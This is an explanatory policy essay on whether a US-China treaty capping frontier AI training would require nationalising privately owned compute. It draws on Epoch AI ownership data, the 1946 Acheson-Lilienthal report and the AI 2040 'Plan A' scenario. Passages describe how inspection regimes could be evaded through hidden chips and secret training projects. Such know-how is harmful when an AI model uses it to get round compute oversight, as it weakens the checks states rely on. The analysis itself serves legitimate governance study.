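# Binding international commitments on AI compute and private ownership

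## What is owned, what is promised, and to whom

Frontier compute is the stock of AI chips and data centres large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. In training, thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write a program. The same chips can do both jobs. Private companies own most of them, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States.

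Suppose a US president expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task, within a few years. Neither the United States nor China wants to slow down alone, because the other would pull ahead, so the president offers China a treaty under which both countries stop training models above an agreed size. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, US and Chinese action based on a similar bargain delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

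The difficulty for the negotiators is that they are bargaining over machines that private companies own. When Washington and Moscow limited nuclear missiles, each government made promises about weapons in its own arsenal. But the five largest AI data centres in the world belong to five different companies, none of which is a party to the talks. It is therefore unclear whether the president can make a binding commitment (a promise between states that is an obligation in international law) about these data centres, or whether the government must take them over first.

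### Who owns frontier compute

A typical AI chip has a different designer, manufacturer, owner and user. Nvidia is the leading designer, and its products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips inside AI data centres. Nvidia gives up ownership when it sells a chip, and the buyer is usually a very large cloud company that rents out computing time. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the fullest public estimates of these purchases. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

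The companies that make the best-known models mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Sometimes the owner is a competitor. The largest site, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but Epoch AI lists its rival Anthropic as a user from June 2026.

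Outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cites Meta's planned Hyperion site as an upcoming example. Other data centres are collateral for loans. A treaty that reduced what a data centre could earn would therefore also affect investors and lenders who have never trained a model or rented out a chip.

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s, or roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit of measurement.) Government rules that applied only to these developers would miss the rest, which the cloud companies use for advertising and search and to serve thousands of other customers.

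Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. A US negotiator would want China's commitments to cover these chips too, which would require finding them first.

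China's compute also belongs largely to companies, so a Chinese leader who signed the treaty would be making promises about other people's property too. The American promise would simply cover far more of it. These were the largest sites in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
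| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The numbers are rough because Epoch AI infers many of them from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about one power estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, no plausible error would close the gap with China, where Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

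### Two meanings of a guarantee

To "guarantee the use of compute to a foreign power" can mean two things. A guarantee of limits is a promise that compute will not be used for certain work, such as training above an agreed ceiling. The foreign power's worry is then that the chips are running when they should not be. A guarantee of access is a promise that the foreign power will be able to use certain compute, or the models that run on it, in which case it worries that somebody will switch the chips off.

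The most fully drafted guarantee of limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of superintelligence halted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while inference on existing models could continue. Nobody could legally keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside these facilities.

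The plan relies heavily on inspectors because a large data centre could reach the ceiling very quickly. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its rated peak. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling. The chips at Colossus 2 would need eleven minutes if they could all work on one run at that efficiency. A foreign power therefore gains little from knowing only a large data centre's location and size. It has to know what the chips are doing, and a developer can move the same chips between permitted inference and forbidden training. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other.

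A guarantee of access meets a different need, that of countries with almost no frontier compute of their own, including many US allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. It adds that all the big publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the single site at New Carlisle. If AI becomes as important to an economy as electricity, these countries will depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

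Some plans offer countries access to AI in return for accepting limits. In *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, countries other than the two superpowers follow the rules and receive data centres on their territory, use of the AI models and a share of the wealth. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage countries to join.

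A promise of "access" could bind different companies, depending on whether a foreign government wants chips on its own soil, computing hours on chips in Indiana, or only the right to use a model. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic owns the models. A promise of computing hours would bind Amazon alone, but a promise that a foreign ministry could keep using Anthropic's models would need both companies, since the models need chips to run. The quantity is also hard to set. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. A fixed number of chips would soon be a small share of the total, while a fixed percentage would take more hardware from its owners every year.

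### What each guarantee takes from the owner

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that can be separated. The four that matter most for a data centre are the rights to use it, exclude others, take the income and sell. Neither kind of guarantee has to take every right from the owner.

| The owner's right | Under a guarantee of limits | Under a guarantee of access |
|---|---|---|
| To use | Lost for forbidden work, such as training above the ceiling; kept for the rest | Lost for the capacity set aside for the foreign power |
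| To exclude others | Lost towards inspectors | Lost towards the foreign user, whom the owner may not refuse or cut off |
| To take income | Kept, but smaller if the forbidden work was profitable | Kept if the foreign power pays the market price; otherwise reduced or lost |
| To sell | Kept only for approved buyers and monitored sites | Kept only if the buyer takes on the obligation |

How much an owner loses depends on the terms. If the ceiling were far above anything companies currently train, the loss in the first row would barely affect SpaceXAI, though the company would still have to admit foreign inspectors. A ceiling of 10^24 operations would limit Colossus 2 to inference and training small models, a severe restriction on a project that Epoch AI expects to cost $58 billion when complete. Granting access can be a very small burden by comparison if the foreign power pays like any other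 customer. The owner then mainly gives up the freedom to stop serving that power, which matters little in normal times but a great deal in a shortage or a war.

In a takeover, also called nationalisation, a government acquires ownership of AI companies or their compute, and with it the whole bundle of rights. Disputes over whether a guarantee "requires" a takeover are often about whether the few rights in the table are enough, or whether the state also needs those the owner would keep.

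### Four kinds of promise

The United States can make a binding international promise as a treaty or as an executive agreement. Under the US constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty. The president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, either on the president's own authority or on authority Congress has given by statute. The difference would be small for China on paper, since international law treats both as binding on the United States. It is larger at home, because a promise about private data centres may well need new laws and money, which only Congress can supply.

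Either instrument binds the state. The United States would owe China a result and would have to use its own law to make Oracle deliver it, though Oracle itself would ordinarily owe China nothing. If that law were too weak, the United States would still be in breach, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. After a serious breach, the other state may suspend or end its own performance and may claim reparation. It can rarely go to court, because international courts hear only cases between states that have accepted their jurisdiction.

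A political declaration creates no legal obligation, but a government that breaks one damages its reputation and may face retaliation. The US government regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments. Astral Codex Ten observes that the deal barely lasted two years, whereas the START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades. Two cases are weak evidence that the legal form made the difference. Russia suspended New START in 2023 even though it was legally binding, and the treaty expired in 2026.

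A commercial contract binds a company and its customer. If the company fails to deliver, the customer can sue for damages or go to arbitration, but the company's home state owes nothing unless it has signed an agreement of its own. Much foreign access to American compute already rests on such contracts. Epoch AI notes that current US rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing time outside China, subject to sanctions screening and restrictions on how they use it. No government has promised them that this will continue. The US government can end it through export control, its legal power to forbid or license the supply of goods, software or services to foreigners, and contracts usually excuse a supplier from performing when the law forbids it. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, though the government has since rescinded the caps. A foreign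 power that wants guaranteed access therefore has to worry about the seller's government as much as the seller.

### Four views and three questions

Writers fall into four camps. Some hold that a government can make binding promises only about what it owns, so a deal on superintelligence requires a government takeover. Others favour supervised private operation, in which companies keep ownership and profits while the state licenses, inspects and limits what they do. Foreign inspectors may also check the chips and workloads at monitored data centres. A third camp would have countries share ownership of the compute, so that the foreign power holds a stake as well as a promise. The fourth would leave compute in private hands and give no binding guarantees about it.

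They disagree over three questions. Can a state hold private owners to limits it has agreed with a foreign power? Can it promise a foreign power access to its companies' compute, and keep that promise when its own citizens want the same chips? And would the foreign power have reason to believe either promise? Both face the commitment problem, which is that a promise both sides want now can fail because one side will later gain by breaking it.

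## The view that a binding deal requires public ownership

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project announced its *AI 2040* scenario. In a comment under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that the scenario never considers an obvious move, which is for the US government to take over the AI companies. The reader doubted that the country could have both a deal with China and private owners. Written out as premises, the argument is:

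1. Either the government believes that superintelligence is coming and is dangerous, or it does not.
2. A government that believes this will not leave superintelligence to private companies.
3. A government that does not believe it has no reason to make a deal with China.
4. So a government that makes a deal with China will also take over its AI companies.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it only predicts what a frightened government would do. The same fear would cause both the treaty and the takeover, so the two could always occur together even if the treaty didn't need the takeover. To show that a deal requires public ownership, the argument also needs the premise that a government cannot police private owners well enough to keep its promise.

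The reader's case for expecting a takeover is mostly political. The reader argues that if AI becomes the main issue in a presidential election and voters dislike the companies, the candidate with the simplest answer will win, and that the simplest answer is to take the companies over. The reader also cites Prohibition as evidence that the United States is capable of drastic measures. For legal authority, the reader points to past nationalisations and to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

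### Other writers who expect state control

The best-known claim that governments will step in comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every kind of mental work). Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Gruber (2026) quotes, argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have an incentive to destroy that company. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, takes up Thompson's further point that Americans elect their government but did not elect Anthropic's managers.

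*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar point about legitimacy, arguing that after a certain stage a company would be making decisions that affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues from espionage instead, and considers it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every leading US lab. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, suggests he may not think it likely.

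These writers support the claim that alarm leads to state control, but an alarmed government could take over the companies without signing a deal. Aschenbrenner expects the government project to grow out of a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has called for a programme like the Manhattan Project (the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb) dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

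Others want public ownership without expecting superintelligence. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful. They would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if investors abandon them, because the public would still find the companies' products useful.

### The 1946 case against relying on inspection

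The reader's argument needs the further claim that a government cannot adequately police owners it has left in place. That claim has a precedent in atomic energy. In January 1946, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of the technology. The committee's five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and senior executives from Monsanto and General Electric. They first tried to design an inspection system, but after seven weeks they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Inspection would fail, they wrote, if the material for bombs could still be produced by national governments "or by private organizations under their control".

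The consultants started from the fact that peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so an inspector has to judge what the operator intends to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students, and Americans would resent the intrusion as much as anyone. Inspectors would need to understand the technology as well as the people they watched did, yet few able scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

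The consultants proposed that an international agency own and run all the dangerous operations, from uranium mines to the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light". Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running power reactors on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. If a country diverted the fuel from one of these reactors, the consultants thought it might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

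AI chips share the feature that worried the consultants most, and a violation could come with far less warning. Colossus 2 could exceed the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty within minutes, so an inspector who finds a data centre running only permitted inference in the morning knows little about what it will run that afternoon.

But this argument does not support a US takeover. The consultants thought the prospects for safety "hopeless" if either nations or their citizens carried on dangerous work. If the US nationalised Colossus 2, a nation would own the site instead of a citizen, and China would have much the same reason to fear it. The consultants proposed international ownership, which is closer to the proposals for countries to share ownership of compute. UN negotiations over a US plan that drew on their work ended in deadlock, so nobody learned whether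 international ownership would have worked.

The red light also does not depend on who owns the material, because it comes from a rule about who may hold it and where. A later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would have let the agency use leases to control uranium it did not own. The institute's limit on chips outside monitored facilities works the same way. A secret data centre is a violation whatever it computes, but companies can still own the monitored ones. Inspectors then have the harder task of checking what the chips inside those facilities are doing, as they would if a government owned the facilities.

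### Belief comes in degrees

Most people who take the danger seriously fall somewhere between belief and disbelief, but the reader's first premise sorts governments into one or the other. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A president who put the chance at 10% would have ample reason to seek a treaty, but might still hesitate to seize several of the world's largest companies over something that will probably not happen.

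A government could also want a deal about lesser dangers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that the United States and China notify each other before releasing models with serious cyber or biological risks, report incidents and agree on how to communicate in a crisis. A government could make these modest promises without believing in superintelligence. It would have to be much more worried to accept a ceiling on training that idled a large part of its own industry, so the reader's third premise is roughly right about the treaty that matters here.

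### Control without ownership

The reader also assumes that a government has to own the companies to control them. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, disputed this two years before *AI 2040* appeared. They were responding to Aschenbrenner's prediction, and they expected the US government to tighten its control step by step and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this process "soft nationalization". It was a forecast, and they did not recommend any of the measures. They grouped the government's options into thirteen sets, each running from light to heavy:

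| Set of powers | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data and incidents | Permanent government staff inside the company |
| Management | Advisory posts | Government choice of key executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on training above a threshold |
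| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | Ban on particular uses |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment or even conscription |
| Research information | Classification of some research | Government ownership of intellectual property |
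| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Mandatory outside audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in the hands of a federal agency |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | A complete buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Most of these powers have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at private nuclear plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. To guarantee limits, the government would mainly use the powers in the rows for oversight, development, compute and containment. It could require approval for each large training run, cap the compute one project may use, post staff at the site and hold an off switch, while Amazon or Oracle remained the owner. To guarantee access, it could decide which customers a company must serve.

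The boundary is blurred in the heavy versions. State ownership of the main clusters is a takeover of compute, even if the companies keep their models and staff, and a complete buyout is a takeover by any definition. Ownership can also be partial. The federal government has been acquiring stakes in private companies, a practice that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a government could also start its own AI project or form a partnership with companies instead of nationalising them.

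Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons to expect something short of full nationalisation. Policymakers would fear losing the country's technological lead, the legal and financial obstacles would be enormous, and lighter measures could achieve the same security goals. The first two reasons weaken as a government grows more alarmed, and in a severe enough emergency Congress could find the money and change the law. The third still holds if inspections and limits on compute work, because a frightened government would then gain little by also owning the facilities. Without effective inspections and limits, the case for private ownership is weak, however expensive nationalisation would be.

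Cheng and Katzke accept that some dangers would call for a takeover. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys out all the shareholders, takes over the staff and restricts the technology to its own use. It also bans similar private research nationwide, because owning one company would not stop others from developing the same technology.

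By mid-2026, The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalisation was already under way in the United States. It expected AI companies to come to resemble defence contractors, with private shareholders, classified work and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. It thought a full takeover would become a serious option only after lesser controls had failed or a crisis had struck, for example if a company completed a major training run that the government learned about too late. It expected Beijing to be slower still to take formal ownership, because the party and state can already steer private companies through licences, procurement and the allocation of compute. If so, a US government that nationalised its companies for the sake of a treaty would be going further than China, its treaty partner.

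The Defense Production Act, which the reader cites as authority for a takeover, might also give the government control without ownership. Under the act, the government can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can direct the distribution of materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might use these powers to reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalisation, but the companies would still belong to their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this in practice, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

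### A model of the government's choice

A simple model shows when a government would stop at a deal with private owners and when it would go on to a takeover. Let *p* be its credence, meaning the probability it assigns to superintelligence being near and dangerous. If the danger is real and the government does nothing, the country loses 100 units. A deal with private owners averts a share *e* of that loss and costs 4 units. A takeover on top of the deal averts a further share *d* and costs 6 more. The expected value of each choice is then:

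- No deal: 0
- Deal with private owners: 100*pe* − 4
- Deal and takeover: 100*p*(*e* + *d*) − 10

Suppose first that inspectors can police private owners fairly well, so that *e* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1. The private deal is worth more than no deal when 40*p* exceeds 4, or at a credence above 0.10. The takeover adds 10*p* and subtracts 6, so it is worth adding only above 0.60. Between 0.10 and 0.60, the government does best to sign the treaty and leave the companies in private hands.

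If companies can easily evade the rules, so that *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, a private deal beats doing nothing only once *p* passes 0.40. Combining the deal with a takeover beats doing nothing once *p* passes 10/60, or about 0.17, and from there on it also beats the private deal, so a deal with private owners is never the best choice.

| Credence *p* | Private deal, *e* = 0.4 | With takeover, *d* = 0.1 | Private deal, *e* = 0.1 | With takeover, *d* = 0.5 |
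|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | −7.5 | −3.5 | −7 |
| 0.30 | **8** | 5 | −1 | **8** |
| 0.80 | 28 | **30** | 4 | **38** |

The best choice in each case is in bold, and at a credence of 0.05 it is to do nothing. At 0.30, two governments that fear superintelligence equally would make opposite decisions about ownership because they disagree about how well they can police a company.

With these costs, a private deal is best at some credence whenever *d* is less than one and a half times *e* and *e* is above 0.04. The reader's argument works only if *d* is larger than that. The argument is stronger when the government has no doubts (*p* = 1), since even the favourable first case then gives 40 for the takeover and 36 for the private deal. But if *d* were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the private deal would win by 36 to 35, and no amount of fear would justify a takeover. The dilemma therefore depends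 on how much control ownership adds.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *e* or *d*. Ownership may add something, because a government owner could enforce a limit without going to court and would have less to gain from selling forbidden work. Its staff would also run the machines, so it would have the detailed knowledge that the 1946 consultants thought inspectors would lack. But the foreign power would still have to check what the chips were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a fully centralised US project develop technology to verify international limits on AI, including mechanisms built into the chips. *d* could also be negative. The Cairo Review warns that each country tends to see the other's closer control of its AI companies as preparation for military use. If a takeover convinced China that the data centres had become a weapons programme, China might abandon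 the limits the takeover was meant to secure.

### What a takeover would cost

The model's 6 units stand for several different losses, many of which concern people, who can resign. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that such companies depend on a few researchers whose know-how nobody has written down. Many of them are already rich and can easily move to a competitor. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to alter a model against the company's wishes, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors and customers follow, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. There is some evidence for the scenario's premise. Meta offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote in 2026,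 had still not rejoined the leading US labs.

These losses matter less under a treaty than in a race. If both countries have agreed to stop training larger models, a slower laboratory is not a serious problem, and a company does not need enthusiastic staff to comply. But a government worried about superintelligence would want to keep senior alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, and they are the first to leave in jhallard's scenario. Some might also take their knowledge to a country outside the agreement.

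Taking over only the data centres would avoid much of this, since the hardware would remain even if employees resigned. jhallard thinks another lab could be using a seized data centre within weeks if it had the staff to run it. But the seizure would still alarm investors, who value AI companies on the assumption of rapid growth. The companies have used that confidence to sign contracts for billions or tens of billions of dollars of future computing. jhallard expects that if the government seized one company's assets, investors would lower their valuations of the whole industry, leaving less money for new data centres. A government that wanted a slowdown might accept this, but one that had promised its allies more compute could not.

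The US constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Cheng and Katzke noted in 2024 that Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and doubted that the government could afford them. Data centres alone would cost less, but Colossus 2, at its projected cost of $58 billion, would still use up more than a quarter of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give as the size of the federal research portfolio. Ackerman thinks the owners of AI companies should get nothing, because the issue is whether the people or the companies are sovereign. He acknowledges that France paid its industries huge sums when it nationalised them in the 1980s. Schneier and Sanders would wait until the companies failed, which would lower the price, but a company that seemed close to building superintelligence would probably be expensive.

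Some of these costs may fall over time. As AI automates more of the research, jhallard suggests, a company will depend less on people who can quit and more on a few executives, whom governments know how to pressure. In the model's first case, if the extra cost of a takeover fell from 6 units to 2, the credence needed to justify one would drop from 0.60 to 0.20. A government that accepts private ownership this year could therefore come to favor a takeover even if its fear of superintelligence didn't grow.

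A takeover would also put the most powerful AI under the control of whoever runs the executive branch. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders objected to their proposal for this reason, and one predicted that the current administration would use the technology for authoritarian control. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but superintelligence could be an exception.

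Public ownership can take forms that don't put the president in charge. Schneier and Sanders would have Congress oversee the research laboratories and would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility, under local or regional owners. That would spread power more widely, but the federal government would again be making promises about data centres it did not own. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep a single federal project and have Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to veto new training runs and expansions of an AI system's permissions. The project would also have internal auditors and a plan for an attempted power grab from within. The board's veto would suit a guarantee of limits, since it could only stop training, but it could obstruct a guarantee of access if serving the foreign government required training a new model or giving an existing one wider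 permissions.

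## The view that companies can keep their compute under mutual inspection

A government can veto a training run without owning the company that wants to carry it out. *AI 2040* applies this idea to a US-China deal, and nobody has yet published a fuller design that leaves frontier compute in private hands. It presents its recommended course, Plan A, as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. The AI Futures Project offers the story as what should happen, without claiming that it will. Five of the scenario's authors put the odds of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements (Hamamoto, 2026).

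### The deal, step by step

In the story, the US president proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check every step itself.

The governments would begin by controlling who can buy new chips. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and Astral Codex Ten points out that all of these are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The governments would order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they do. Nvidia would keep its business but could no longer sell to anyone it liked.

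Finding the chips that already exist takes about a year. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100 equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their large purchases and sales, and so do their suppliers. Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year the count includes every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100 equivalents.

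Meanwhile, the two governments pause all new training. Companies can keep selling inference, but each side installs devices in the other's data centres to detect new training runs. The chips then go to monitored data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop.

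Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on model capability. Most of the world has joined the deal by then, through a body called the Consortium, but the United States and China jointly decide how fast to raise the ceiling. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. The next five years are spent learning how to trust such systems before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

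### The chips nobody can find

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario has a slightly different figure, as Hamamoto notes. After a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. About 1% of sales can't be traced to a location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because the chips were scrapped. Analysts find half of this missing compute by using satellite images to locate data centres. For the rest, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

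One of the supplements, quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort to cheat, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the US side is also competent, so the true share could be higher.

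These small percentages still amount to millions of chips. If 2,800 H100 equivalents make up 0.001% of the world's compute in 2029, the total is 280 million H100 equivalents. Half a percent of that is 1.4 million, about as much as Colossus 2 has now, and 1.5% is 4.2 million.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10% chance of success. A reader replied that China might find a secret project worthwhile even if it failed, since the deal would have slowed America down.

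These estimates matter to private owners because the more a government worries about hidden chips, the smaller the collections it will want to register and inspect.

### What the companies keep and what they lose

The companies stay private throughout the scenario. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to an AI policy commentator, denies proposing nationalisation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models and selling them to businesses. Each company works on alignment in its own way, and regulators ban only the most dangerous research practices. Nvidia continues to make large profits.

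The authors accept that developers' profits would fall "dramatically" in the short run compared with an unregulated race. The causes would be the slowdown and a policy they call total research transparency, under which companies would publish nearly all their research, including the code that trains their models. Most of the training data would be kept in a restricted database that only AI auditors could examine in full. The finished models would stay secret, because the authors also want to ban the release of advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

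A developer would therefore keep its product but could not keep secret how it was made. In the scenario, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and nobody has much reason to spend money on finding a better algorithm. The scenario is designed this way because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once other people know it. The aim is for AI to improve through larger training runs rather than new methods.

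The governments also cap total compute and sell hardware owners permits for it. The fees from these permits, and from similar ones for robots, fund a dividend for every American adult. The parties also agree to divide the world's compute and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. The American share would be about half the 72% that Epoch AI estimates for recent years. In the story, total compute grows so fast that American owners would still have many more chips than they do today.

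Only some of these losses are necessary for a guarantee of limits:

| | What happens under Plan A | Is it needed to guarantee limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies keep it | Does not arise |
| Training | Allowed below the ceiling | Yes, since the ceiling is the promise |
| Choice of workload | Lost for banned kinds of research | Yes |
| Location | Monitored sites, with many new ones abroad | Monitoring is needed; foreign sites serve only as a deterrent |
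| Secrecy of research | Almost entirely lost | Helpful, but a weaker rule might be enough |
| Profit | Kept, but much lower for developers | No |

One of the authors told a commenter that Plan A does not depend on total research transparency and could work with looser rules. A US government that wanted only to keep its promise to China could therefore leave its companies richer than Plan A does. But it would lose some benefits that the authors value for other reasons, such as letting the public check how companies train their models.

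### Mutually assured compute destruction

In the story, world compute reaches 60 billion H100 equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 total. Nearly all of it does permitted work, but its owners could switch it to forbidden training the day the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a defector could also use every algorithm that companies had published and the Consortium had banned. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week.

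Plan A is designed so that the chips would not survive the collapse of the deal. The United States and China would each build new data centres where the other could most easily seize them. The American ones would go in Mongolia, on China's border, and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep the United States from getting them. In Mongolia, China would move to seize the American sites, and the United States would destroy its chips. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Its one-page summary for policymakers, issued in September 2026, recommends self-destruct switches on data centres.

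This is the part of Plan A that fits worst with private ownership. An American company with a data centre in Mongolia would own an asset that its own government had prepared to destroy in a dispute that didn't involve the company. Lenders who hold data centres as collateral would charge for the risk or refuse to take it. The government could promise to cover the loss, but it would then be insuring an enormous stock of chips against damage caused by its own foreign policy.

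*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the build-up of compute, provided that governments prepare in advance for the deal to fail. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests an alternative with fewer chips, which would hold AI back mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms and would also be easier to enforce. There would be less compute to destroy and less need to threaten to destroy it. Nvidia and the cloud companies would bear more of the cost, because they would sell and rent out far less hardware.

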